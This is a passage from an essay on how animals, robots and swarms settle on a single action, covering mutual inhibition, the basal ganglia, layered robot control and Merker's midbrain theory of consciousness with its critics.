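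The two inhibitory connections can have different strengths, so an antelope doesn't have to ignore a lion until the danger is twice as pressing as its thirst. Suppose fleeing inhibits drinking with a strength of 3, and drinking inhibits fleeing with a strength of 1.2. If drinking were active at 0.9, the antelope would run once the input to fleeing passed 1.08, but if fleeing were active at 0.9, it wouldn't stop to drink until the input to drinking passed 2.7.

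Real brains contain circuits like this. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space* (Prescott, 2007), a review of how nervous systems evolved to select actions, describes one that switches mammals between sleep and waking. A group of cells in the hypothalamus fires mainly during sleep, and groups in the brainstem fire fastest during waking. The sleep and waking groups inhibit each other, so the animal switches quickly and spends little time in between. Another group of cells keeps the switch from flipping too easily.

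### Does mutual inhibition help an animal?

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, tested the benefit in a simulation. Their animal starts midway between food and water, short of both, and always moves towards whichever it is more motivated to get. It can't eat or drink while travelling. The simulation ends at a random time, and the animal's penalty is the square of its remaining food deficit plus the square of its remaining water deficit, so one large deficit is penalised more than two moderate ones.

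The researchers varied the travel time, the chance of interruption and the strength of the links between the two motivations. In every combination of travel time and interruption rate, animals had the lowest penalty when their motivations inhibited each other and this inhibition was stronger than the rate at which each motivation decayed by itself (*w* above 1). One motivation then rose as the other fell, and the animal switched less often. This persistence is useful only because switching takes time. If travel were instant, the best policy would be to bring the two deficits level and then alternate rapidly between food and water.

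This shows why natural selection might favour mutual inhibition, but not that animals use it. Marshall and colleagues note that two earlier models, one with inhibition between motivations and one without, produced behaviour so similar that observers could hardly tell them apart. Their own model also includes a rule that the animal acts on its highest motivation, and they don't say what makes that comparison. The two-unit example with strong inhibition doesn't need this rule because the losing group has no activity left to compare.

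### The basal ganglia as a central selector

An animal with hundreds of possible actions might still do better with a central mechanism. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) propose in *The basal ganglia* that vertebrates have one in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The robot controller described earlier imitates these structures.

On their account, many brain regions can command movements in parallel. Each region sends its command towards the motor system and also signals to the basal ganglia how urgent the command is. The output cells of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the motor areas, so they block every command by default. When one command has the most support, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting its route to the muscles and continue to inhibit the others. They don't need to work out how to perform the movement.

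Some of the best evidence comes from experiments that used drugs to remove this inhibition from a rat's midbrain. The rat seemed unable to stop itself from turning towards anything that touched its whiskers and biting it, and it didn't get used to the touch as a normal rat would. Yet it coordinated its head and mouth well, which suggests that other circuits organise the movement and the basal ganglia determine whether it occurs. If the inhibition never lifts, the animal hardly moves. Redgrave and colleagues connect this with Parkinson's disease, in which people have trouble starting movements and switching between them.

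The proposal also explains why a chosen action persists. Releasing the winning command from inhibition may strengthen it through a feedback loop, while the losing commands weaken. When something urgent happens, another pathway can briefly increase the inhibition on all commands, which pauses the current action and gives a new one a chance to win.

The argument for a central selector is mainly that it requires less wiring. If each of *n* competitors inhibits every other directly, they need *n*(*n* − 1) connections. If each instead has one connection to a central selector and one back, they need only 2*n*.

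| Competitors | Connections for mutual inhibition | Connections for a central selector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 380 | 40 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

With two competitors, a central selector needs more connections than linking the competitors directly to each other. With twenty, it needs 340 fewer, and adding a twenty-first competitor takes 2 new connections instead of 40. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, and Prescott adds that large brains can't be as densely interconnected as small ones. Redgrave and colleagues also think a separate selector is easier for evolution to improve, because a change to how an animal chews, for example, is less likely to disrupt how it selects actions.

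A central selector still has to resolve the competition inside itself. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that it does this partly through local mutual inhibition, though in 1999 nobody had identified the connections responsible. If they are right, competitors interact even when there is a central selector, but they do so in a small space where the connections can be short.

They also deny that all selection happens in the basal ganglia. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because separate selections can control different muscles. But some possible combinations are unwise, such as walking forwards while looking backwards, so the brain also needs higher-level selections that limit the lower ones. On their view, one competition might settle that the animal will look for food, another that it will walk to a particular bush, and a third which muscles it will use. The unity of its behaviour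 then depends both on each level settling on one option and on how the levels constrain each other.

Prescott describes evidence that animals can select some actions without the basal ganglia. Infant rats switch between activities before their basal ganglia have developed, and so do adult animals after surgeons have removed the forebrain and much of the midbrain. He suggests that a network in the core of the brainstem handles basic selection in these cases. In 2017 the neuroscientists David Thura and Paul Cisek questioned whether the basal ganglia choose between actions at all. They recorded from monkeys deciding which of two targets to reach for, and found that activity in the basal ganglia didn't favour either target during deliberation but reflected how urgent it was to commit to one. The result concerns one kind of reaching task, but it counts against the idea that the brain makes all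 its choices in the basal ganglia.

### Jellyfish, flatworms and the origin of a centre

Jellyfish have no brain, but some can escape danger as a unit. To swim away, a jellyfish has to contract its whole bell at once, even if something touched it on only one side. Prescott describes how a large species, *Polyorchis*, does this. The nerve signal changes shape as it travels round the bell, and muscles further along respond to the altered signal after a shorter delay. This shorter delay makes up for the signal's longer journey, so all the muscles contract together without any part of the animal having to signal them all at once.

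Jellyfish can resolve conflicts too. The common moon jellyfish has one nerve net for swimming and another for feeding. The two nets have few connections between them, but activity in the feeding net can slow or speed up the swimming rhythm. In another jellyfish, *Aglantha*, the escape circuit can override slow swimming, and the slow-swimming circuit can also use parts of the escape circuit. Prescott concludes that *Aglantha* has no part specialised for selecting actions.

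The marine flatworm *Notoplana*, by contrast, needs its brain to feed normally. When its rear edge touches food, an intact worm takes hold of the food, turns its front end round, and uses its front edge to push the food into its mouth. When researchers removed the brain, the worm no longer turned. It passed the food along its underside directly to its mouth, and kept doing so after its gut was full. When they left the brain in place but cut the main rear nerves on one side, the worm fed normally on the intact side and like a brainless worm on the other.

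The biologists Harold Koopowitz and Larry Keenan inferred that brains evolved because animals with a left and a right side needed to stop the two sides from doing contradictory things. Flatworm brains contain many cells with fibres that cross from one side to the other, and some of these cells work in linked pairs. The hypothesis would explain why a round jellyfish can manage without a brain when a flatworm can't. It remains a hypothesis about animals that lived more than 500 million years ago, but the surgery shows that a living flatworm's brain coordinates reflexes that can each operate without it.

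So a central decision-maker can be a good way to settle on one action, and for animals of a certain shape and size it may be almost unavoidable. But that doesn't mean every agent needs one.

### Robots built in layers

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986), the roboticist Rodney Brooks set out to build robots without a central planner. Most robots at the time were designed to work in stages, sensing their surroundings, building a model of them, making a plan and then carrying it out. Brooks instead divided the work into layers by activity. One layer avoids obstacles, the next makes the robot wander, and the next makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Each layer connects sensors to motors, and engineers can add a new layer without altering the old ones.

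The layers pursue their goals at the same time. A higher layer can replace the signals inside a lower one, which otherwise continues as before. The robot has no shared memory, and within each layer no module is in charge of the others. The design is also robust, because the lower layers still produce sensible behaviour if a higher layer fails to produce anything in time.

A robot of this kind settles on single actions even though influence runs mainly one way, with higher layers able to suppress lower ones but not the reverse. It therefore lacks full system-level integration. Redgrave and colleagues note that the designer has to fix the priorities in advance, which becomes difficult as the robot gets more complicated. A fixed order would serve an antelope badly, because it sometimes has to let fear override thirst and sometimes has to risk a drink.

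Some impulses don't need to compete, because mixing two actions is harmful only when the mixture is worse than either one alone. The obstacle-avoiding part of Brooks's robot treats each nearby object as a force pushing the robot away, and adds these forces to a pull in the direction the robot was already heading. The resulting compromise takes the robot round a chair on its way to a door. But an antelope that averaged "towards the water" and "away from the lion" might stand still or drift sideways.

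Other robots avoid conflict because the conditions that trigger their modules can't occur together. Prescott describes a wall-following robot by the computer scientist Maja Matarić. One module steers it towards the wall when the wall is too far away, another steers it away when the wall is too close, and a third drives it forwards the rest of the time. The wall can't be both too far and too close, so the two steering modules never compete. The historical review *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a similar point from a 1991 paper by Brooks: "There are no choices to be made," because the state of the world largely determines what the robot does. But the antelope can easily be thirsty when a lion appears, and then something in it has to keep one response from interfering with the other.

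### Reaching, swarming and eight arms

Paul Cisek's theory of how primates choose movements, which he called the affordance competition hypothesis in 2007, also does without the chain of stages. An affordance is a possibility for action that the surroundings offer, such as grasping a cup within reach. Cisek proposed that the brain begins to prepare several movements at once, rather than identifying the objects in front of it, deciding what to do and then planning the movement, as in the usual picture. These preparations compete while information about their value arrives from elsewhere.

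He and John Kalaska had found evidence for this in monkeys. They showed a monkey two possible targets in opposite directions, and later gave it a colour cue identifying the correct one. While the monkey waited, cells in its premotor cortex, which is involved in preparing movements, were active for both reaches. When the cue appeared, activity for the correct reach grew and activity for the other declined. The monkey had been preparing both movements before it chose one. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige place this competition in circuits spanning the frontal and parietal cortex, where value and context eventually determine which action is selected.

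Cisek later described a decision as a "distributed consensus". Possible actions compete in several brain regions, some concerned with movements and others with the value of their outcomes. A strong bias in any region can spread to the rest until they all favour one action. A monkey might pick the left cup because it contains juice or because its arm is already on the left, so the process can begin in different regions. This integration is more demanding than that of Brooks's layers because influence runs in many directions, but it doesn't require a region that collects the results and selects the action.

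People can watch honeybees reach a consensus. When a colony splits, a swarm leaves with a queen and hangs from a branch while scouts search for a new home. A scout that finds a good hole returns and dances on the swarm's surface to recruit others to visit it. The swarm has to pick one site because it has only one queen and can't thrive if it splits up.

In 2012 the biologist Thomas Seeley and colleagues including Marshall reported how scouts for different sites interact. They offered swarms two identical nest boxes and marked the scouts at each box with a different colour of paint. A scout sometimes butts a dancing bee with her head and gives a short buzz, which biologists call a stop signal. The dancers received these signals mainly from scouts that had visited the other box, and stopped dancing as a result.

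The scouts for one site therefore inhibit the scouts for the other, as the two groups of neurons do in the antelope. Using a mathematical model of the swarm, Seeley's team found that support for two equally good sites could stay balanced without stop signals, but that with them a small chance lead could grow until one site won. Marshall and colleagues note that the same kind of inhibition appears in models of decision-making in the brain. No bee has to compare the sites, count the dancers or know that there is a disagreement. The neurons and the bees have almost nothing physical in common, so settling on one option seems to depend on causal organisation rather than on any particular material.

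The octopus is an intermediate case, because it has a large brain but its arms control much of their own movement. About two-thirds of its half a billion neurons are in the arms. In 2001 the neuroscientist Germán Sumbre and his colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain, then stimulated the arm's nerve cord or touched its skin. The arm extended with a bend travelling from base to tip, much as it does when an intact octopus reaches for something. The brain therefore doesn't have to control each moment of a reach.

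The arms aren't eight separate agents, though. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues trained octopuses to put one arm through a transparent maze to get food. Part of the route was out of the water, so the arm couldn't follow a chemical trail, and the octopus had to find the right compartment by sight. Most of the animals learned to do it. The brain can direct a single arm, and the arm can handle the details of extending itself. The octopus may show that the parts of a unified agent can be quite independent, as long as they don't pull the whole animal in incompatible directions.

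In all these systems, something prevents rival actions from going ahead together. In the swarm it is the scouts' effects on each other, in Brooks's robot it is one-way suppression, and in the rat it is partly a central selector. Whenever incompatible actions can be triggered at the same time, a unified agent needs interaction strong enough to leave one of them in control, but that interaction doesn't have to happen in a single place.

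### Dennett's inner theatre

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people find it hard to accept that the brain can settle on an action without a central decision-maker because they imagine a place in the brain where the senses send their results and someone watches and issues orders. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called this tempting picture the Cartesian theatre. He named it after Descartes, who thought the soul interacted with the brain at the pineal gland, but many people who don't believe in a soul still picture the brain this way.

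An inner observer would have to do everything the theory was supposed to explain. If an antelope can respond to a lion only because something inside it sees the lion and decides to run, we still have to explain how that observer sees and decides. Explaining this with a second observer inside the first starts an endless regress.

This objection doesn't apply to the basal ganglia as Redgrave and colleagues describe them, because their central selector doesn't require an inner observer. It receives signals about the strength of competing commands and lifts the inhibition on one of them, without needing to recognise a lion or understand what water is for. Dennett accepted explanations that divide an intelligent system into parts that are each much less intelligent, since the regress then ends in parts simple enough to be machines.

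Dennett's second objection is about time. Suppose a red spot flashes on a screen and a green spot then flashes a short distance away. People often report seeing a single spot that changed from red to green as it moved. But the brain can't fill in that change until the green flash arrives. Perhaps it delays the experience until then, or perhaps people first experience two separate flashes and the brain then revises their memory. Dennett argued that no fact settles which explanation is right, because there is no point in the brain that information must reach to become conscious. He proposed that the brain produces and revises many partial accounts in parallel, which he called multiple drafts.

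The claim that no fact settles what the person experienced is controversial. Someone might think there was a definite experience even if neither the person nor a scientist could discover what it was like. It is easier to accept that the brain has no finish line where activity becomes conscious, but this doesn't count against unified experience. An experience could depend on activity across much of the brain, just as a swarm's choice depends on many bees. Dennett's argument does undermine the inference that an antelope which combines thirst and fear must have a place in its brain where they are shown together.

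Brooks reached a similar view of control. The blog post *Brooks and a robot having a hug* (2013) quotes him as saying that in his robots "There is no central purposeful locus of control," and that only an observer attributes one to them. The post compares this with Dennett's multiple drafts model and notes that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky influenced both men. But Brooks was explaining how to build a robot that moves around a room, while Dennett was explaining what it is to be conscious, so the robots' success supports Dennett only on the point that coherent behaviour doesn't need a central decision-maker.

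### Is there a decision between perceiving and acting?

In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) traces the perceive-think-act model of behavior back to philosophers who believed in a nonphysical mind. A mind outside the physical world would need perception to learn about the world and action to carry out its will. Cisek thinks scientists replaced the nonphysical mind with a computational process but kept perception and action on either side of it. They then looked for decision-making between the two, but found signs of it throughout the brain. He suggests starting from evolution instead, because early animals controlled their interactions with the world before they had anything like a separate system for thought.

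In 2026 the psychologist Thomas James made a stronger claim in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. He argued that sensorimotor processes cause actions, and that decisions and decision processes don't. According to Neuroscience News' *Why the Brain Doesn’t Need Choices to Generate Intent*, James compares a decision to an object's centre of mass, which is useful to talk about but can't push anything. He also gives the example of a wall-following robot that looks as though it has a strategy, although its builders put in only sensory and motor modules and connections between them. James thinks it is simpler to explain human behaviour in the same way than to suppose that people have a central controller.

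James has good reason to object to a separate stage for decisions. Cisek's monkeys began preparing two movements before they knew which one to make, so deciding and preparing overlapped. But this overlap doesn't show that there is no decision process. In the two-unit example, no third unit decides, but one group silences the other through a physical process that determines whether the antelope drinks. It seems reasonable to call that process a decision, and it is less abstract than a centre of mass.

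Another of James's comparisons supports this answer. He says that when people report that "the university" took action during a protest, they leave out the meetings and the phone call to the police. The report may be too vague for a historian, but the meetings and the call did happen and had effects. Similarly, "the antelope decided to run" might be a vague description of real interactions among its neurons. The robot shows that behaviour can look strategic without a strategy, but it can't show that people work this way, particularly since a person can compare two flats for a week before signing a lease, while a wall-follower only has to respond to its distance from the wall.

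### Do these mechanisms need experience?

None of these mechanisms gives us a reason to posit experience. Once we know the inputs to the two groups of neurons, the strength of the inhibition and which group was active first, we can work out what the antelope does. Adding that the antelope feels afraid doesn't change the prediction. The sleep switch is an even clearer case because it can take an animal from dreamless sleep to waking, so it apparently works when the animal isn't experiencing anything.

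Girard and colleagues put a model of the basal ganglia into a robot that had to "survive" in a laboratory by switching between activities. Compared with a controller that picked the strongest option, the model avoided dithering and saved energy. Animals get these benefits from persisting with an action, and the model's design explains them without any reference to subjective experience.

Interaction strong enough to produce a single outcome is also extremely common. An ordinary computer stores some of its data in pairs of electronic gates. Whichever gate is on keeps the other off, so the pair stays in one state until a signal flips it. If this were enough for experience, a phone would contain an enormous number of tiny subjects. Someone could accept that, but most people who link integration to experience have a richer kind of integration in mind.

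They could fairly reply that these models would leave experience out even if it were present. A diagram of the circuits that make a person pull her hand off a hot stove doesn't include pain, but the pain is real. So a model that works without including experience is weak evidence that an antelope has none. It does mean that the case for experience has to rest on something other than the need to settle on one action.

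If consciousness has a role in action selection, it is perhaps most likely to help set the inputs. In the two-unit example, these were set at 1.0 for the lion and 0.9 for thirst, without explanation. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the strength of a command could depend on the overall firing of a group of cells, adjusted by context and past learning. A lion that has just eaten is less dangerous than one that is crouching, and a waterhole matters more if the next one is a day's walk away. Something has to adjust the competing commands to reflect these facts before a circuit can select one. Someone who thinks consciousness is necessary can accept that an unconscious switch makes the final selection and still claim that the antelope takes in its situation through experience.

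## Is conscious experience how animals decide what to do next?

How strongly water should attract an antelope depends on how thirsty the antelope is, where the water is, and whether the antelope is standing, lying down or already running the other way. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argued that vertebrates use conscious experience to combine this information. On his theory, when an antelope experiences itself in front of a pool, thirsty and afraid, that experience is part of how its brain works out what to do next.

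### Needs, targets and movements

Merker divides an animal's decision about what to do next into three parts: ranking its needs (motivation), picking something in its surroundings to approach or avoid (target selection), and picking a way of moving its body (action selection). "Action selection" in his theory is therefore only one part of the decision.

The three depend on each other. Suppose a drink is worth 8 points to a thirsty antelope and a meal is worth 5. The pool is behind it at the top of a steep bank, so the effort of getting there takes off 6 points. The grass is one step ahead, which takes off 1. That leaves 2 points for drinking and 4 for grazing, so the antelope should graze first. If it ranked its needs before considering where anything was, it would climb the bank. But if it were already at the top, getting to the pool might take off only 1 point, and it should drink first.

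Merker calls this mutual dependence the "selection triangle". He accepts that an animal could settle the three matters separately and still behave sensibly. But it can be more efficient to let them influence each other, which requires a shared format. He extends McFarland and Sibly's argument for a common currency, which was about comparing one need with another. The antelope on the bank also has to compare its needs with distances, obstacles and the position of its own legs.

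### A model body in a model world

These kinds of information reach the brain in different forms. Suppose the antelope's eyes point 30 degrees to the left of its nose, and it sees the lion 20 degrees to the right of where it is looking. The lion is then 10 degrees to the left of the antelope's nose, which is also the direction the antelope hears the growl come from. The two directions match only after the brain has allowed for the position of the eyes, and neither signal specifies which neck muscles to contract. The lion's image on the retina also shifts whenever the antelope's eyes move, even if the lion is lying still.

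Merker proposes that the brain handles this with a simulation, in which a model of the animal's body sits inside a model of its surroundings and both use the same spatial coordinates. The model world stays still when the eyes move. The angle between the model head and the model lion is the angle the real head has to turn. The animal's needs make some targets more attractive than others. The simulation represents what is happening now rather than possible futures, much as a navigation screen shows a car's current position on a map.

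The coordinates need an origin, and Merker puts it inside the head of the model body, near the eyes. He thinks this is where we seem to be when we are conscious. Experimenters have measured where people seem to be looking from and found a single point behind the bridge of the nose. We have two eyes but seem to look out through one opening in the front of the head. If we really looked out from that point, he says, we would see the inside of our own faces, so he concludes that the body we experience is a model with a piece missing.

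Merker's final and boldest step is to claim that organising a simulation in this way "constitutes a conscious mode of function". On this view, the world and body the antelope experiences are the simulated ones, and its thirst and fear are the influence of its needs on what happens in the simulation. This would explain why people don't notice the gases in their blood until they begin to suffocate and have to act.

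### The bottleneck

Merker places the original version of this simulation in the upper brainstem, which is much older than the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of a mammal's brain. The superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain, helps turn the eyes and head. Its stacked layers hold maps of space from vision, hearing and touch. The deeper layers also receive signals about needs from the hypothalamus and signals about actions from the basal ganglia, so all three corners of the triangle meet there.

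Merker looks below the cortex partly for anatomical reasons. In *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, Merker (2013) estimates that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 20 billion neurons but can affect behaviour only through about 100,000 motor neurons, a ratio of 200,000 to one. No motor neuron lies above the midbrain, so everything the forebrain contributes to behaviour has to pass through the narrow junction beneath it. Merker thinks that around this junction, the brain converts the many things the cortex can process at once into the few the body can do at once.

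The anatomy shows that much information must be lost on the way to the muscles, but not that the choice happens at the narrowest point. Drivers leaving an island may all have to cross the same bridge, even though they chose their destinations before reaching it. Merker answers that the cortex often doesn't determine the final action. When a person resolves to keep still and then gives way to fear or pain, a lower, less sophisticated structure has overridden the cortex.

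Experiments on monkeys suggest that the colliculus helps choose targets. In a commentary published with Merker's article, the neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis describes a study in which monkeys' eyes often jumped to the wrong object when researchers temporarily inactivated the part of the colliculus that represented the target. In another study, weak electrical stimulation of the colliculus changed which of two moving objects a monkey followed, whichever direction its eyes had to move. But Krauzlis points out that the colliculus could be passing on choices that other regions have made, which these experiments can't easily rule out.

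The psychologists Sam Doesburg and Lawrence Ward object that the midbrain doesn't represent colour and shape in nearly enough detail to account for what people see. In his later paper, Merker calculates in reply that about 164,000 picture elements are enough to reproduce everything a person can make out with one eye, apart from colour, because vision is sharp only near the centre. He estimates that a few million neurons could represent everything people sense at a given moment, and several small structures below the cortex have that many. He has kept his account of what the simulation does but now suggests that it may be in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that receives signals from both the cortex and the colliculus.

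### Sight restored by a second injury

In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague reported an experiment in which he removed the visual areas at the back of one hemisphere in cats. The cats stopped responding to visual stimuli on the opposite side and seemed permanently blind there. When he then removed the superior colliculus on the side of the brain he had left intact, they began to turn towards things on their blind side again. Cutting some of the fibres that connect the two colliculi had the same effect.

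A second injury can help because removing cortex deprives the colliculus on the same side of its usual cortical input, while strong inhibition still arrives from the other side of the brainstem. The second injury partly corrects this imbalance, and the colliculus starts to work again. The cats regained the ability to turn towards moving objects and approach them, but they still couldn't tell one pattern from another.

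The Sprague effect is a good reason not to assume that a piece of cortex was responsible for an ability just because an animal lost the ability when it lost the cortex. In these cats, part of the loss came from a midbrain structure that was still there but had stopped working. Merker thinks neuroscientists have credited the cortex with too much because they ignore effects of this kind, and he seems to be right on this point.

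It is unclear whether the cats had visual experiences. Doesburg and Ward compare them with people who have blindsight, who can also locate things on their blind side but say they see nothing. Researchers have attributed this ability to the colliculus. If they are right, the colliculus can guide behaviour without experience, even in people who are conscious of other things. Merker could reply that a blindsight patient's midbrain is probably out of balance too, so it is a poor guide to what a healthy midbrain does. That would protect his theory from the objection, but it wouldn't give us a reason to think the cats had regained any experience.

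### Life without a cortex

If the upper brainstem can determine what an animal does, an animal should be able to behave coherently after losing its cortex, and rats can. Merker reports that rats without a cortex stand, climb, groom, swim, play and defend themselves. They can also mate, though they omit or bungle some of the steps. Females that lost their cortex soon after birth can raise pups. Cats that lost theirs in infancy find their way around by sight and touch, and can learn to use visual cues to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

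The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp gave each of sixteen students two adult rats, one intact and one that had lost its neocortex at three days old. After watching them for two hours, twelve students picked the wrong rat as the normal one. If all sixteen had guessed at random, twelve or more would have been wrong only about 4% of the time. Panksepp thought they were misled because the rats without a neocortex were livelier and more engaged with their surroundings, while the intact ones were timid.

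These animals had more than a brainstem. Merker acknowledges that some of their behaviour depends on the basal ganglia, which the surgeons had left in place. The neuroscientist Walter Freeman asked how much of the older cortex, which handles smell and supports memory for places, had also survived. He had seen animals that had lost all their cortex and part of the basal ganglia, and as far as he could tell they no longer pursued goals.

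Some children are born with hydranencephaly, a condition in which fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be, often because a stroke before birth destroyed the tissue. Doctors have routinely classified these children as vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. Merker joined an internet group for their parents and carers, read more than 26,000 of its messages, and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old, and recorded four hours of video.

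He found them alert and responsive. They smiled and laughed, and fussed or arched their backs when they disliked something. They responded differently to familiar people and preferred particular toys, tunes or videos. When a parent played with them, they could go from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some of the children kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or used switches to turn on their favourite toys, and were visibly pleased when it worked. They also had absence seizures, which in other people are brief lapses of consciousness. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and his colleagues had assessed four children with little or no cortex, and judged all four conscious by the standards of an ordinary neurological examination.

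Merker gives good reasons to doubt that remaining cortex explains what the children can do. They generally hear better than they see, even though part of the visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly and the auditory cortex rarely does. He also cites a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper described in 1926. She smiled even though she had no brain tissue above the thalamus and her thalamus didn't work.

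These observations are weak evidence. Merker knew what he hoped to find, the families had volunteered, there was no control group, and no one blind to the hypothesis scored the videos. The psychologist Robert Glassman warns that people also respond warmly to dolls and animated films, and he suspects that the apparent eye contact in one photograph may be a response to a voice. Because the children lacked a cortex from before birth, their brainstems may also have developed differently from other people's.

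If the observations are all accurate, they show that a child or a rat can coordinate perception, motivation and movement with little or no neocortex. One person might infer that consciousness doesn't need a neocortex. Another, already convinced that it does, could infer that coordinated action doesn't need consciousness. Both conclusions fit the observations. To choose between them, we need some independent reason to believe that this kind of coordination is felt.

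The doubt matters in medicine. Parents told Merker that doctors were sometimes surprised to be asked for pain relief for a child who was crying during a procedure. A doctor who isn't sure whether a child can feel pain has good reason to give pain relief.

### Why should the simulation be felt?

Merker's argument has a gap between an animal's needs and the simulation, and another between the simulation and experience.

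Merker allows that an animal could settle its needs, targets and movements independently, so he can't claim that acting at all requires the simulation. He argues that an animal does better with it, but could lose it and still function, as a well-organised army can keep fighting after losing its commander. Monkeys with damage to the colliculus can still move their eyes to a target, though they make a smaller range of movements and are hard to distract. So consciousness would at most be part of a good design for animals like us, which is the weaker of the two main senses in which unified action-selection might require it.

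The army comparison also makes the theory hard to test. If an animal keeps most of its behaviour after losing the supposed centre of consciousness, its behaviour can show very little about whether the centre was there. Merker suggests that another structure, the zona incerta, may make the final choice between competing actions, because it exchanges signals with about fifty other parts of the nervous system. Rats with damage there have no obvious problems, but he expects them to divide their time and effort less well as their needs and opportunities change. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require careful measurement. The clinical psychologist Daniel Collerton and the neuroscientist Elaine Perry add that damage to the colliculus generally impairs turning towards things but doesn't abolish consciousness.

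Merker does make one prediction about experience itself, that the system centred on the colliculus should be involved whenever one thing replaces another in someone's consciousness, even if the eyes don't move. Merker cites a 2006 brain-imaging study of an illusion in which a sound affects what people see. The colliculus was more active when people experienced the illusion than when they didn't, although the lights and sounds were the same. But activity in the primary visual cortex also differed, which was the study's main finding, so it doesn't single out the colliculus.

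The second gap is larger. Engineers can build a machine that locates itself on a map, keeps the map steady as it moves, and heads for its charger when its battery runs low. The psychologist Allen Gardner, who admired Merker's theory, pointed out in 2007 that he owned a robot vacuum cleaner that backed away from obstacles, followed walls, spent longer on dirty patches and looked for its charging station when it needed to recharge. He saw no sign that such tasks require consciousness. Merker could reply that the robot lacks something essential, such as a map with its origin inside a model head. But an engineer could presumably add that, and it's hard to see why moving the map's origin would make the robot conscious.

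His best answer is probably that the simulation and experience have the same structure. We experience a stable world around a body, from a point inside the head, with various feelings that move us to act, and he says the brain has to model all of this to act well. If he is right, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were unrelated. But we would also expect their structures to match if the midbrain organised information unconsciously and another part of the brain turned it into experience. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt suggests something like this. He agrees that the upper brainstem controls much of what animals do, but thinks the simulation may become conscious only when the thalamus and cortex are involved. He also notes that people have vivid experiences in dreams, when they are barely responding to their surroundings.

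Collerton and Perry instead object that Merker defines consciousness so broadly that almost any animal with a brain would qualify. Merker quotes a dictionary that describes consciousness as a state or activity characterised by "sensation, emotion, volition, or thought". They say that if "sensation" only means receiving a signal and responding to it, many machines would be conscious too.

This isn't quite fair as a criticism of Merker's definition. He says he means the condition that makes any experience possible, and he denies that a box jellyfish has it, although it has eyes and can steer, because its nervous system lacks the arrangement he thinks matters. The criticism is much more damaging to the way he identifies consciousness in practice, because his evidence about the children consists of responses, preferences and simple learning. Doesburg and Ward point out that box jellyfish hunt,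 mate and steer around obstacles, and may well have preferences that they can learn. Perhaps the children, too, can do such things without consciousness, or perhaps the jellyfish is conscious.

The psychologist Anton Coenen thinks Merker has explained wakefulness and mistaken it for experience. He compares the brainstem to a car's engine, and the cortex and thalamus to the rest of the car. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the last: that the brainstem helps to keep people awake, which is uncontroversial; that it can keep a creature awake without a cortex; and that experiences occur in the brainstem. He thinks Merker supports the second claim much better than the third. He proposes finding out whether children with hydranencephaly have anything like the sleep in which other people do most of their dreaming. If they do, that would be some evidence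 that they have experiences, though not proof.

### Does an insect brain do the same work?

Merker contrasts vertebrates with insects, which control much of their movement through clusters of neurons spread along the body. A vertebrate dies within seconds of losing its brain, but an ant's body survives and, with the right stimulation, still performs many complicated movements. Merker says the insect brain is, in a sense, only the cluster at the front and doesn't necessarily command the rest. If so, an insect might settle on single actions without any central simulation.

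In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein accepted Merker's account of vertebrates and used it to argue that insects are conscious. They claimed that the insect brain also combines information about the animal's surroundings, position and needs into a single model that guides its behaviour. Much of this seems to happen in the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the brain. The year before, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman had recorded brain activity in fruit flies walking on a ball in front of a screen. In a ring-shaped part of the central complex, a patch of activity moved round like a compass needle as the fly turned, and it kept tracking the turns in the dark.

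The brainless ant is weaker evidence for Merker's contrast than it first appears. An ant's body can walk and groom without a brain, but, as Merker says, its movements have no relation to anything at a distance. We would expect this if the limbs handled the details of movement while the brain handled direction and choice, much as an octopus's arm can extend itself without selecting the target.

Barron and Klein also compared how animals look for food. A hungry roundworm moves about more until it happens on a promising chemical trail. A hungry ant or bee can return to a place where it has found food before, which requires it to remember the place and keep track of its own position. They concluded that the worm lacks the integrated model that the insect has. The zoologist Emmanuel Gilissen had already described a similar case in his commentary on Merker. *Portia*, a jumping spider about a centimetre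 long, hunts other spiders and will take a detour that leads away from its prey and puts the prey out of sight. Its eyes have only thousands of light-sensitive cells, compared with more than 150 million in a human retina.

Navigation doesn't prove that an animal has a single model of the world, though. In 2011 the biologists Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner simulated an insect that stored separate memories for different journeys and had no overall map. The simulation reproduced much of what real insects do, including some behaviour that other researchers had taken as evidence for a map. Even if each part of the fly's central complex works as Barron and Klein describe, biologists would still have to show that the fly combines the information from all of them with its needs in one place.

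The neuroscientist Brian Key and two colleagues rejected the argument's premise that the midbrain is enough for experience in vertebrates. If it isn't, we can't learn what flies feel by finding something similar in them. The biologist Shelley Adamo asked in the title of her reply whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or redefined it.

Barron and Klein's argument depends on Merker's theory, but it also makes that theory harder to apply only to vertebrates. The insect's central complex and the vertebrate's midbrain look quite different, but anyone who thinks the midbrain produces experience because of the work it does should take insect experience seriously if the central complex does the same work. Someone who finds it absurd that a fly feels anything may prefer to deny that this work is sufficient for experience. They could instead say that the particular structure of the vertebrate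 brain matters, but then the selection triangle would no longer explain why we are conscious.

### Does pleasure connect needs to goals?

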